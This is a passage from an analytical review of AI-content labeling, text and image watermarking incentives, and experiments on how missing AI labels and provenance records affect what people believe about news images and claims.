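Under the rule, a creator who uses AI can either admit it or hide it:

$$\text{admit: }(1-r)\phi v-\delta c,\qquad \text{hide: }(1-r)\big[\beta(\phi t v-F)+(1-\beta)v\big]-\delta c .$$

Here $F$ is the penalty the platform sets, and $t$, a number below 1, reflects the extra distrust viewers feel towards someone caught hiding AI use. A creator who works without AI earns $1-r-c$ in every case. The platform first chooses whether to have a rule and how high to set the penalty. Creators then choose how to work and whether to disclose, and viewers respond.

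Wu, Zhang and Mehra illustrate the model with $\beta=0.6$, $t=0.8$, $r=0.3$ and $c=0.5$. Suppose also that AI cuts a creator's costs by 28% and produces work as good as a human's, so that $v=1$. Their equations then give these results:

| | Detector only | With a disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 33% | 20% |
| Items that are AI-made and unlabeled | 13% | 0% |
| Platform's revenue per creator | 0.290 | 0.294 |
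| Average profit per creator | 0.223 | 0.214 |

The platform gains slightly from the rule because the cost savings from AI go entirely to creators. With only a detector in place, a creator whose audience dislikes AI may still use it, since the work is cheaper and has a 40% chance of escaping the label. In this example, AI items earn 0.9 on average and human-made ones earn 1, so each switch to AI tends to lower the platform's revenue. Under the rule, creators can no longer openly leave AI work unlabeled, and some of them go back to working without AI. At $v=1$, the distrust that follows getting caught is enough to deter hiding, so no penalty is needed.

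As AI improves, the platform stops wanting that result. While some creators would still work without AI and the penalty is high enough to prevent all hiding, the rule raises the platform's revenue only if

$$v<1+\frac{c(1-\delta)}{1-r}.$$

In the example, the limit is 1.2. Above this limit, the average AI item earns more than a human-made one, and the platform would prefer more AI items.

The platform's preference also depends on how much AI cuts costs. At $v=1.2$, it prefers the rule when the savings are between 28% and 91%. With smaller savings, few creators use AI that their audience dislikes, so the rule has little to correct. With larger savings, creators will use AI even if they must label it, so the rule mostly adds labels that put viewers off. This is the basis for Wu, Zhang and Mehra's main conclusion that a platform should require disclosure only when the quality of AI content and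 its cost advantage are both moderate. In their equations, however, nobody uses AI below the lower limit on quality, so the result there is the same with or without the rule, although they write that the platform prefers no rule.

They also describe how the best penalty changes as AI improves. At first the platform sets it high enough to stop all creators from hiding their AI use, later it tolerates some hiding, and finally it drops the penalty. With the other numbers unchanged and $v=1.5$, about 42% of creators work without AI, 21% hide their use and 36% disclose it. Creators with the most hostile audiences avoid AI, those with the most accepting audiences disclose it because they lose little by doing so, and those in between hide it. But at $v=1.5$ the platform would earn more with no disclosure rule, and the proofs show that this is always true in the final stage. That stage therefore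 describes a platform that has to keep a disclosure rule, perhaps because the law requires it.

Two other results affect how much we can rely on platforms to label content. Once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit under either policy, because it puts unwelcome labels on popular items. Wu, Zhang and Mehra find that a disclosure rule always reduces creators' total profit, so creators as a group have reason to oppose it even when the platform gains. The rule reduces the amount of unlabeled AI content, but it raises the average quality of creators' work only when AI work is worse than human work.

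These conclusions depend on Wu, Zhang and Mehra's assumption that viewers value an undetected AI item at its full quality and never become suspicious of unlabeled items in general. In the first example, one unlabeled item in six is AI-made when the platform relies on its detector, yet viewers trust all unlabeled items equally. If viewers grew suspicious, human creators would lose revenue as well, and a rule that removed AI items from the unlabeled group would be worth more to the platform than it is in the model.

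The model also assumes that creators whose work is wrongly flagged can appeal at no cost and always win, which probably makes the rule look better than it is. A detector that is right 60% of the time would wrongly flag 40% of human-made items. Real appeals take time, and under a disclosure rule a false flag also amounts to an accusation of dishonesty.

In the model, every creator also has the same chance of being detected. With watermarks, that chance depends on the generator, and someone who plans to hide AI use can pick one that doesn't mark its output, so the platform has the least power over the people it most needs to deter. The model also measures an item's worth by how much viewers engage with it, so a popular fake war video would count as good content. The results concern what is profitable for a platform, and a society worried about deception might want a disclosure rule long after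 the platform would have dropped it.

*AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation* (Wu, Hu and Chen, 2025) models how watermarks affect skilled creators. In this model, when human work is expensive, AI can help less skilled creators so much that skilled ones leave the platform and the quality of content falls. Watermarks let viewers tell AI work from human work, which keeps skilled creators on the platform if the cost of human work is moderate. Watermarking works better when few people remove the marks and when AI strongly complements human skill.

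They also compare watermarks with an AI detection service. Both improve quality and consumer satisfaction, but skilled creators prefer watermarks when removal is common and detection when removal is rare. This is surprising because watermarks are less effective when removal is common. Perhaps skilled creators use AI themselves and don't mind being able to escape the mark. An overall removal rate has the same weakness as average coverage, because it doesn't show how often the people making fakes remove the mark.

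### Why an AI company might hold back

An AI company's cost of watermarking its generator's output depends on what its rivals do. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) notes that users can switch to a competitor that doesn't mark its output, while much of the benefit of marking goes to people who never paid for it. For example, a watermark may help a newspaper avoid publishing a fake, but the newspaper doesn't pay the AI company for the watermark.

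OpenAI had a text watermark ready for about a year but chose not to use it, The Decoder (2024) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Wall Street Journal (quoted in Willison, 2024). But in another company survey, reported by Search Engine Journal, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. OpenAI also said that people could defeat the watermark by having another AI model reword the text, although it was 99.9% effective according to internal documents.

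The two surveys are consistent, because people can want other people's AI text to be detectable and still prefer that their own isn't. A company that marks its output risks losing users who don't want their own text detected, and the people who benefit from the marking may not be its customers.

A simple example shows why each company might wait for the others. Suppose two AI companies have 100 customers each, and 30 of each company's customers would switch to avoid a watermark. (That is a pessimistic reading of the survey, since using a service less is not the same as leaving it.) Suppose also that marking earns a company goodwill worth 10 customers. The first company's results are then:

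| | Rival doesn't mark | Rival marks |
|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't mark | 100 | 130 |
| Company marks | 80 | 110 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off by 20 if it doesn't mark. The rival faces the same choice, so neither marks and each ends up with 100, although both would have 110 if they marked together. A legal penalty worth more than 20 customers would make marking the better choice for each. But if all 30 reluctant customers could get what they wanted from an unmarked model running on their own computers, marking together would leave each company with 80, and both would have good reason to resist a marking requirement.

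*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that such incentives lead companies towards symbolic marking. Announcing a watermark improves a company's reputation even if outsiders can't check how well it works, whereas a strong, publicly verifiable watermark brings costs and risks. The paper proposes a common standard, with outside audits and penalties for companies that fail them.

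### What has changed since 2024

Several large companies have now adopted text watermarks, mainly for legal reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) attributes the change to regulation. Anthropic says it is marking Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and tells its users that other major developers have signed the same code of practice and will introduce their own watermarks. In the two-company example, marking its text moves Anthropic from the bottom left of the table to the bottom right.

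OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) also endorsed the code, and Google signed it. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) adds Apple and Kakao to the list of companies with which Google shares its SynthID watermark. A company that adopts an existing watermark avoids much of the cost of inventing one. Sharing also reduces the risk of investing in a method that nobody else uses.

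Marking seems to have little effect on quality or speed. Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed and no change in price. It also cites a test in which Google DeepMind gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But that test measured whether people liked the text, so it couldn't show how many would stop using a chatbot because others might detect its writing, which was the problem OpenAI's survey had found.

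OpenAI's current policy suggests that this problem persists. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI is making the watermark a default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU. Businesses that build on its models can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI says the regional approach lets it learn from real use. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which OpenAI is withholding from the general public because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives.

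An optional watermark will attract customers who have legal duties or want to be open about using AI, but someone planning to deceive will leave it off. A default watermark can also mark the output of people who would never have chosen it, including careless deceivers. The difference between OpenAI's policies inside and outside the EU could matter a lot for these people.

Anthropic has gone further by watermarking Claude's text worldwide. It says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and will keep evaluating other approaches. If the old survey was a good guide, some customers outside the EU should now be moving from Claude to unmarked rivals. Comparing the two companies' usage inside and outside the EU would test this better than another survey, though differences between the models would complicate the comparison.

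How much users mind a watermark may also depend on what others do with it. Susser and colleagues expect more people to remove watermarks when platforms use them to ban or moderate individual items, and fewer when researchers use them only to estimate how much AI content there is. They also warn that surveillance could become the main economic incentive for companies to adopt watermarks, because an image or video watermark can hold enough information to identify the account that made the file. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing that identifies a user. If companies did start using watermarks to trace people, users who aren't hiding their use of AI would also have a reason to look for a generator that doesn't mark its output.

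## Experiments on what people infer from a missing AI label

The calculations and economic models above rest on assumptions about viewers. In some examples, viewers worked out the odds correctly, while in Wu, Zhang and Mehra's platform model, they trusted unlabeled posts completely. To find out what people do, researchers randomly assign participants to see either a mixture of labeled and unlabeled posts or the same posts with no labels. If the first group finds its unlabeled posts more believable than the second group finds those same posts, the labels on the other posts are the likely reason.

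### Warnings on false headlines

Researchers first ran this kind of test on fact-checking warnings. Platforms attach warnings to stories that fact-checkers dispute, but people can invent stories faster than anyone can check them, so many false stories carry no warning. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked whether readers take a missing warning as a sign that a story is true. They called the resulting rise in belief the implied truth effect.

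If fact-checkers flag some false stories and no true ones, an unflagged story is more likely to be true than an average story. Pennycook and colleagues showed with a formal model that this inference follows from Bayes' theorem. A missing mark lowers the odds that AI made a picture in the same way. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that warnings are "potentially problematic" because the inference is reasonable.

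In their first experiment, 5,271 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, judged the accuracy of headlines. Warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised belief in the headlines without warnings by about 0.011. The rise was only a third as large as the drop, but it can apply to many more headlines. If a platform flagged one in ten false headlines and these figures held, its warnings would add about three times as much belief in false headlines as they removed.

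The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing and used more prominent warnings. Both effects grew, and the rise for headlines without a warning was still about a third of the drop for headlines with one. Among participants who also saw "Verified" tags on some true headlines, the implied truth effect reversed slightly. With warnings alone, an untagged headline might have passed a check or never had one. When true headlines can also carry a tag, readers can infer that an untagged headline probably hasn't been checked.

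First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether AI labels would have an effect similar to that of fact-checking warnings and make unlabeled media seem unmanipulated. The comparison isn't exact, because a warning is about whether a story is true and an AI label is about how someone made a picture. A viewer who sees no AI label might conclude that a camera took the picture, that the event in it happened, or that the caption is true. Different experiments measured different conclusions, which explains some of the differences in their results.

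Early work on AI labels looked only at labeled posts. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that every label tested made people less likely to believe misleading AI images. But each person saw only one post, so nobody could compare a labeled post with an unlabeled one.

### A feed with half of the fakes labeled

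Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran an experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 mock Instagram posts, most of them political. Six contained real news photographs, and the other six contained AI-generated or AI-altered pictures that had already circulated online. One of the AI pictures showed the boxer Mike Tyson in the ring with a Palestinian flag.

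A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random for each person. The labels read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

Both labels lowered belief in the labeled AI pictures by about 0.09, with no detectable difference between the two wordings. Belief in the unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031). This rise, the implied authenticity effect, was about a fifth as large as the drop.

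A rise in belief would make viewers more accurate about real news photographs but less accurate about unlabeled fakes. The rise was 0.024 for the real photographs and 0.011 for the AI pictures. The rise for the AI pictures was not statistically significant, so it might be zero. The difference between the two rises wasn't significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the matter.

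Participants reacted to a missing label much less than someone who knew how the experiment worked and applied Bayes' theorem would have. Half of the AI pictures carried labels, so a missing label should have halved the odds that a picture was fake. Unlabeled real photographs had an average rating of about 0.63. If we treat this as a 63% chance that the picture is real, halving the odds of a fake should raise it to about 77%, a rise of 0.14. The observed rise of 0.024 would make sense if participants thought that only about one AI picture in ten was labeled. Nobody had told them the true share, so they may have assumed something like that, or they may have given the missing label little thought.

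The fakes weren't very convincing even without labels. Their average rating was about 0.27, compared with about 0.18 with labels. A more convincing fake's rating could fall further when it is labeled, and perhaps rise more when it isn't.

The meaning of the 0.019 is also somewhat uncertain. The paper's equation counts everyone in a labeled group as exposed to labels, but its codebook counts only the ratings that came after a person's first label. The posts appeared in random order, so about a quarter of the unlabeled posts would have come before any label. If the researchers followed the equation, the rise after seeing a label would be closer to 0.025.

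With only 12 pictures, a few unusual ones could influence the results. The participants were also not typical Instagram users. Their average age was 31, and they rated their own internet skills at 4.3 out of 5. Only 0.5% were 65 or older, compared with 4% of Instagram users in Germany. Older participants tended to believe the AI pictures more, so the sample had few of the people who are more likely to believe fakes. Belief rose by about 0.002 for each year of age, so a 30-year difference would come to 0.06, or two thirds of the effect of a label.

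*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a much larger study, reports a similar effect in two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images carried labels, people thought the unlabeled content was more authentic. A sample that large can reveal very small changes, so the increase may have been small. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share labeled posts whose claims were true, a problem that labeling more AI images wouldn't fix.

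### Trust and suspicion together

*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found almost no overall effect on unlabeled images. In an initial experiment with political images, people who saw an AI label thought humans had played a smaller part in making the image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels didn't change whether people thought the image's content was true or how willing they said they were to engage with it.

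A follow-up study tested whether seeing labeled AI images changed people's belief that humans had made unlabeled AI images. On average, the belief hardly changed. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to two effects that cancel out. Seeing labels on some AI images suggests that an image without one is authentic, but it also reminds people that AI images are in circulation, which makes them more suspicious in general.

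Other research makes the second effect plausible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb host profiles and said that AI had written some of them. The claim lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, describes Amazon as this kind of mixed environment, because shoppers can't reliably check who wrote a book and can suspect any title. Users who see AI labels on some posts in a feed can also tell that they are in a mixed environment.

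An average effect near zero can occur when some viewers grow more trusting and others more suspicious, or when each viewer feels some of both, so it doesn't show that people ignore missing labels. The balance could also change if people get used to labels and stop feeling suspicious when they see one, but still assume that a platform labels its AI images. The separate effects are less certain than their total because experimenters can randomly assign who sees labels, but not how suspicious people are. Separating the two effects therefore usually takes extra assumptions.

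This result is closer to Pawelczyk and colleagues' than it first appears. Sanderson and colleagues studied unlabeled AI-generated images, and for those the German experiment also found a rise too small to distinguish from zero. The German experiment's clearest effect was on real photographs.

### False claims with real photographs

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the EU, to judge whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts paired true and false claims with both AI-generated and human-made images. For example, a false post with a human-made image might use a real photograph with a caption about a different event.

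One group saw no labels. Another saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image and on nothing else. For the last group, the label was missing from a third of the AI images and appeared on some human-made ones.

Labels could help people in two quite different ways. They might make people think harder about whether each claim is true, or they might simply make people doubt anything with a label. To tell these apart, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated each participant's sensitivity, a measure of how well someone separates true claims from false ones:

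$$d'=z(H)-z(FA).$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims a person accepts, and $FA$ is the share of false claims they accept. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones has a sensitivity of about 1. If that person becomes warier and accepts only 50% of true claims and 15% of false ones, their sensitivity is still about 1, because they believe fewer false claims only by doubting all claims more.

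The participants used labels as a shortcut. When an AI image carried a label, they were less likely to believe the accompanying claim, whether true or false. They also became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. The labels didn't make them pay more attention to whether claims were true or change how confident they felt.

A missing label was correct on those posts with human-made images, but people mistakenly treated the picture's origin as evidence for the caption. The main test combined the two labeled groups, but the faulty labels are unlikely to have caused the rise, since putting an AI label on a human-made image should make people believe it less. Even a platform that labeled every AI image could therefore make its users easier to fool with old photographs and false captions.

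Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer two explanations. People may misread AI labels as warnings about false claims and assume that the platform would have flagged anything untrue. Or the labels may lead people to look for AI fakes and overlook older tricks, such as false captions. The second problem would need a different remedy, because explaining what a label means wouldn't make people look for false captions again. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in an experiment with AI labels on text headlines, so the effect may be limited to pictures.

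Höltervennhoff and colleagues also conclude that people are more likely to believe misinformation with an unlabeled AI image when other images carry labels, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their statistical test compared all the AI images in the group with faulty labels to all those in the group with correct labels, and two thirds of the AI images in the faulty-label group still had labels. Removing the labels from a third of the images should raise average belief in false claims even if people judge those images exactly as they would in a feed with no labels. To show an implied authenticity effect, the researchers would need to compare only the unlabeled AI images with the same images in the control group.

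Participants relied on the labels without trusting them much. Afterwards, 67% of the group that saw a label on every AI image said they had noticed AI images without one, compared with 72% of the group where labels were missing. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but people had trouble telling complete from incomplete labeling. Even so, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

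The researchers couldn't find enough real posts that paired true claims with AI images, so they took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. People may have found it odd that a true story came with a realistic fake picture. The explanation that comes with a label might affect this reaction. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a plain disclaimer.

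### Where the experiments agree

| Study | What people judged | Effect on items without a label or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues | Accuracy of headlines, and whether to share them | A rise about a third as large as the drop for headlines with warnings |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Whether the event happened | A rise of 0.019, clear for real photographs and uncertain for AI images |
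| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Whether the content was authentic | A rise |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Whether humans had made the image | Almost no change for AI images |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Whether the claim was true | More belief in false claims with human-made images |

There is fairly good evidence that AI labels can make some unlabeled content more believable, since different teams found this effect in different countries using different questions. The evidence for unlabeled AI fakes in particular is weak. The best estimates of the effect on them are close to zero and fit a small increase or no increase equally well.

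*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, lists greater belief in unlabeled misleading AI content among the side effects that researchers have reported. It cites five studies, but two are Pawelczyk and colleagues' and Höltervennhoff and colleagues', and the citation also covers other side effects, so it provides less independent confirmation than the number of studies suggests.

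The experiments disagree more about how labels affect beliefs about truth. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, labels changed beliefs about who made an image but not about whether it was true. In the German experiment and *The Unintended Consequences*, labels also lowered belief in the event or the claim. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no effect with written policy arguments. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI model had written the message, others saw one saying that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 95% believed it, but all three groups found the messages about equally accurate and persuasive.

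Perhaps that is because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A photograph is supposed to show that something happened, and it can't do that if AI generated it. We should therefore expect a missing label to matter most for pictures and recordings that people use as evidence.

By contrast, The Debrief describes one study of science posts on social media in which an AI label could make false posts more credible and true ones less credible. If some readers think of AI as a reliable source on science, a missing label might make a post less convincing to them.

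### How many fakes a platform would need to label

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that their estimates could help weigh the benefits of labels against the costs, given a figure for coverage. They don't do the calculation themselves, and the one below is not theirs. Suppose a platform labels a share $k$ of the AI images in its feed. Belief in those images falls by 0.091 (the estimate for the "AI-generated" label), and belief in the rest rises by 0.019. The average change in belief across all AI images is then

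$$-0.091\,k+0.019\,(1-k).$$

Labels reduce belief in AI images overall once $k$ exceeds $0.019/(0.019+0.091)$, or about 17%. With the estimate for AI images alone, 0.011, the threshold is about 11%.

An unlabeled fake may do more harm than a labeled one prevents, since the people who avoid labels are often those who want to deceive. If belief in an unlabeled fake does $w$ times as much harm, and the rise in belief is $s$, the break-even coverage becomes

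$$k^*=\frac{ws}{ws+0.091}.$$

| Harm from an unlabeled fake, relative to a labeled one | Break-even coverage if $s=0.019$ | Break-even coverage if $s=0.011$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 17% | 11% |
| 2 times | 29% | 19% |
| 5 times | 51% | 38% |
| 10 times | 68% | 55% |

So the case for labels depends much more on how harmful the unlabeled fakes are than on which of the two estimates is right. If all fakes are equally harmful, a platform that labels a fifth of them already does some good, but if the unlabeled ones are ten times worse, labeling half of all fakes isn't enough.

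These figures are rough. The confidence interval for the 0.019 alone would allow a break-even point from 6% to 25% in the top row. The direct effect, 0.091, is also uncertain. Measured in standard deviations, the "AI-Generated" label in Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment had about half the effect of the label in the German experiment, and halving the 0.091 would raise the 17% to about 29%. The 0.091 is also slightly biased, because the comparison group for labeled AI images included unlabeled ones that people saw alongside labels. Correcting for this would raise the figures in the table by at most two or three percentage points.

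The calculation also assumes that the rise in belief is the same at every level of coverage, but the experiment measured it only with half of the AI images labeled. Bayes' theorem suggests that the rise should grow with coverage, because a missing label is more reassuring when most AI images have one. The rise must also be zero when nobody sees labels. If it were proportional to coverage and all fakes were equally harmful, labels would reduce overall belief in AI images at any coverage. If unlabeled fakes were instead ten times as harmful, the break-even points would be about 76% and 59%, higher than in the table.

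People's trust in unlabeled images depends on how many labels they see across the whole feed, but labels protect them from deceptive images only when those images are labeled. In the earlier example, a checker could find a mark in only one of 20 deceptive items. If the platform labeled only that one, belief in deceptive items would rise by an average of 0.006 with the AI-only estimate, or 0.014 with the larger one. This harm is small, but it would remain even if the platform labeled 95% of its ordinary AI images, and it would be worse if the rise in belief in unlabeled images grew with coverage. Labels would reduce belief in deceptive images only if the platform labeled more than about 11% to 17% of them.

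The calculation leaves out the benefit to real photographs. In a feed of 1,000 pictures where AI made 400 and the platform labels half of those, labels would take away a total of about 18 points of belief from the labeled fakes, add about 14 to the real photographs and add about 2 to the unlabeled fakes. Nearly all of the change is in the right direction. But this assumes the real photographs have honest captions, as they did in the German experiment. When the captions are false, as in some of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' posts, added trust in real photographs does harm.

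### Surveys, feeds and possible remedies

All of the experiments on AI labels described here took place in surveys, where people had to stop and judge each post. On a real platform, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note, people typically spend only a few seconds on a post. They may miss many labels, which would weaken both the direct effect and the spillover. But months of seeing labels every day might also teach people to expect them on all AI images. The German experiment was too short to measure how strong that expectation would become, since participants saw only 12 posts in about ten minutes.

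Pawelczyk and colleagues have since run two eye-tracking studies of people scrolling through social media. They want to know whether labels sometimes fail because people don't notice them or because people notice them but don't think about what they mean. A platform could go further by showing labels to a random selection of users and comparing what they share with what other users share. Sharing only partly reflects belief, though, because people also share things they find funny or outrageous. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the plain "AI-Generated" label reduced belief but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post.

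Telling people that some AI images have no label may not stop them from treating a missing label as a sign that an image is real. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites fact-checking research in which the implied truth effect persisted after researchers had explained the labeling policy. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a way to test such a notice for AI labels. Participants imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content, and half of them also learn that the system misses some AI content and wrongly labels some human content. Everyone then judges the same four posts, answering separate questions about AI origin, accuracy, trustworthiness and willingness to share or verify. The test could therefore show whether a notice changes what people think about a post's origin without changing whether they believe it.

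If such a notice made people doubt every post equally, they would be warier but no better at telling true from false, which is the problem Höltervennhoff and colleagues found with labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest trying a "Human-made" label alongside the AI label, much like the "Verified" tag that removed the implied truth effect for headlines. To use that label honestly, a platform would need some proof that a picture was real.

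## Experiments on real media without proof of origin

A signed record can prove a picture's origin to viewers, but only if they notice and understand it. Most real pictures don't have one. People may reject a real picture because it lacks a signed record, especially if other pictures have them. They may also reject it because they suspect any picture of being AI-made, or because they believe a politician or army officer who has something to hide and says it is fake.

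### Signed records in a social media feed

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. On five-point scales, people rated how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again with an icon on each item that opened a record of who made it and how it was edited. The researchers followed C2PA's design guidelines and received funding from C2PA. They invented plausible signers for the records but based the histories on fact-checks and photo credits.

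The records worked well against fakes. Two of the nine items were deceptive composites, and their records showed the original pictures. Belief in the false claims about the composites fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

Honest posts gained much less. About half of the participants saw a feed in which every record was in order. Among them, trust in posts with true claims rose by 0.05 points and belief in the claims by 0.02, and neither change was clearly different from zero. Ratings had room to improve, since the average was still 1.4 points from the correct answer. The economic example above assumed that a signature nobody can forge raises viewers' confidence to the maximum. If signatures do as little for honest posts as they did here, photographers have much less reason to sign than in that example.

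The other participants saw a feed in which some records were "incomplete" or "invalid". A record becomes incomplete when someone edits the file with software that doesn't update the record, which can happen innocently. It becomes invalid when someone tampers with it. The only honest post with an incomplete record was a news article with a real photograph. People who saw the word "incomplete" trusted the article about 0.48 points less, and believed its claim about 0.43 points less, than people who saw it with a complete record. An invalid record on another honest news article lowered both ratings by more than a full point.

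One of the deceptive composites also had an incomplete record in this feed, but the notice made no detectable difference there, probably because the editing history had already exposed the composite. In this small set of posts, the notice harmed an honest article without helping to expose a fake.

Feng and colleagues think people confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "something more condemning of the information". Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the display at 4.1 out of 5. The researchers deliberately left the terms unexplained, because platforms often launch such notices without a tutorial. The icon also changed colour when there was a problem, which some people took as a warning about the image itself. A neutral icon and a short explanation might reduce the harm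 to honest posts.

A complete record can also mislead. Some of the real, unedited pictures came with false claims, such as a photo of a meteor passing over a volcano with a claim that the meteor had fallen into it. Among the unedited lifestyle posts, the records raised belief in the claims by 0.21 points on average but did not make people's judgments more accurate, so false claims must have gained about as much belief as true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar mistake with AI labels, when participants treated a picture's origin as evidence for its caption.

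Every post in the second feed had a record, though some were incomplete, so nobody saw a signed picture next to an unsigned one. A missing signature might reduce trust less than the word "incomplete", because nothing on the screen points it out. But people did compare posts with others in the same feed. Complete records earned about 0.08 points more trust in the feed with faulty records than in the feed where every record was in order. The "Verified" tags in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment likewise changed how people treated the headlines around them.

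### Real photographs mistaken for AI

LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) tested public disclosure histories only on AI-generated or AI-altered images, so their study can't show whether such a history helps a real photograph. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested a real photograph with a photographer's credit, one of the oldest labels used to vouch for a picture.

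Adena and colleagues gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California, from the academic news site The Conversation. Some people saw the original news agency photograph, with or without the credit. Others saw a closely matched picture made with OpenAI's DALL·E, with or without an "AI-generated image" label. The experiment therefore varied both the source and the label. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out, most studies of such labels keep the true source the same throughout, usually by showing only human-made items, so they can measure the effect of the label but not of the source. After reading, participants could ask for the site's newsletter, and the researchers asked whether the picture was AI-generated only after that.

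| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI, labeled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a credit or label, people called the real photograph AI-generated about as often as they did the AI picture. The question raised the possibility of AI and allowed only "yes" or "no", so people who had no idea had to guess, and the nearly half who called the photograph AI-generated had not necessarily doubted it while reading. Only about half of the people shown the explicit AI label believed it, which suggests that many never noticed the line under the picture or soon forgot it.

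The credit reduced the share of people who mistook the real photograph for AI by 4.3 percentage points, a relative drop of about a tenth. With roughly 700 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Anyone can type a credit, so a cryptographic signature is stronger evidence. But readers who don't look below the picture will miss a notice about either one.

Adena and colleagues found that newsletter demand and perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among readers who believed the picture was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph. They didn't randomly assign these beliefs, though, so readers who already disliked the article or distrusted the site may have been quicker to call its photograph fake.

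To deal with this, they ran a further analysis using the randomly assigned labels. Labeling the AI picture raised the share who thought it was AI-generated by about 10 percentage points more than crediting the real one did. They used this difference to estimate the effect of the belief itself. The estimate for perceived quality was negative and statistically significant, but the one for newsletter demand was too imprecise to be useful. The method also assumes that a label affects readers only by changing what they believe about the picture, but some readers may think less of a site for announcing that it uses AI, even if they had already guessed it.

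In one of the paper's headline results, among people who got the picture's origin wrong, those who saw the AI picture were about 10 points more likely to want the newsletter than those who saw the real one. People who misjudged the AI picture thought it was real, and people who misjudged the real one thought it was AI, so this result is another measure of the gap between those who believed their picture was real and those who didn't. It doesn't show that undetected AI pictures attract readers. Once Adena and colleagues grouped people by belief, which picture they had seen made no systematic difference.

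If the belief really lowers newsletter demand by 10 points, a credit that changes the minds of 4.3% of readers would raise demand by only about 0.4 points. The experiment could rule out only average effects larger than 5.5 to 7.8 points. Its finding of no average effect therefore doesn't show that vouching for real photographs is pointless for publishers, though it suggests that the benefit will be small as long as few readers notice the credit.

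### Warnings, lessons and party loyalty

Adena and colleagues asked participants to judge one ordinary news photograph, but suspicion may be stronger when people have a reason to want a recording to be false. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), people often mistook real videos for deepfakes when they showed a politician from their own party in a scandal, a pattern that uniform distrust of video would not produce.

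Public warnings about deepfakes might add to the suspicion. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) cites studies by Luo and colleagues and by Van Der Meer and colleagues as evidence that awareness of misinformation can make accurate information less credible too. This matters because most people see far more accurate news than invented news.

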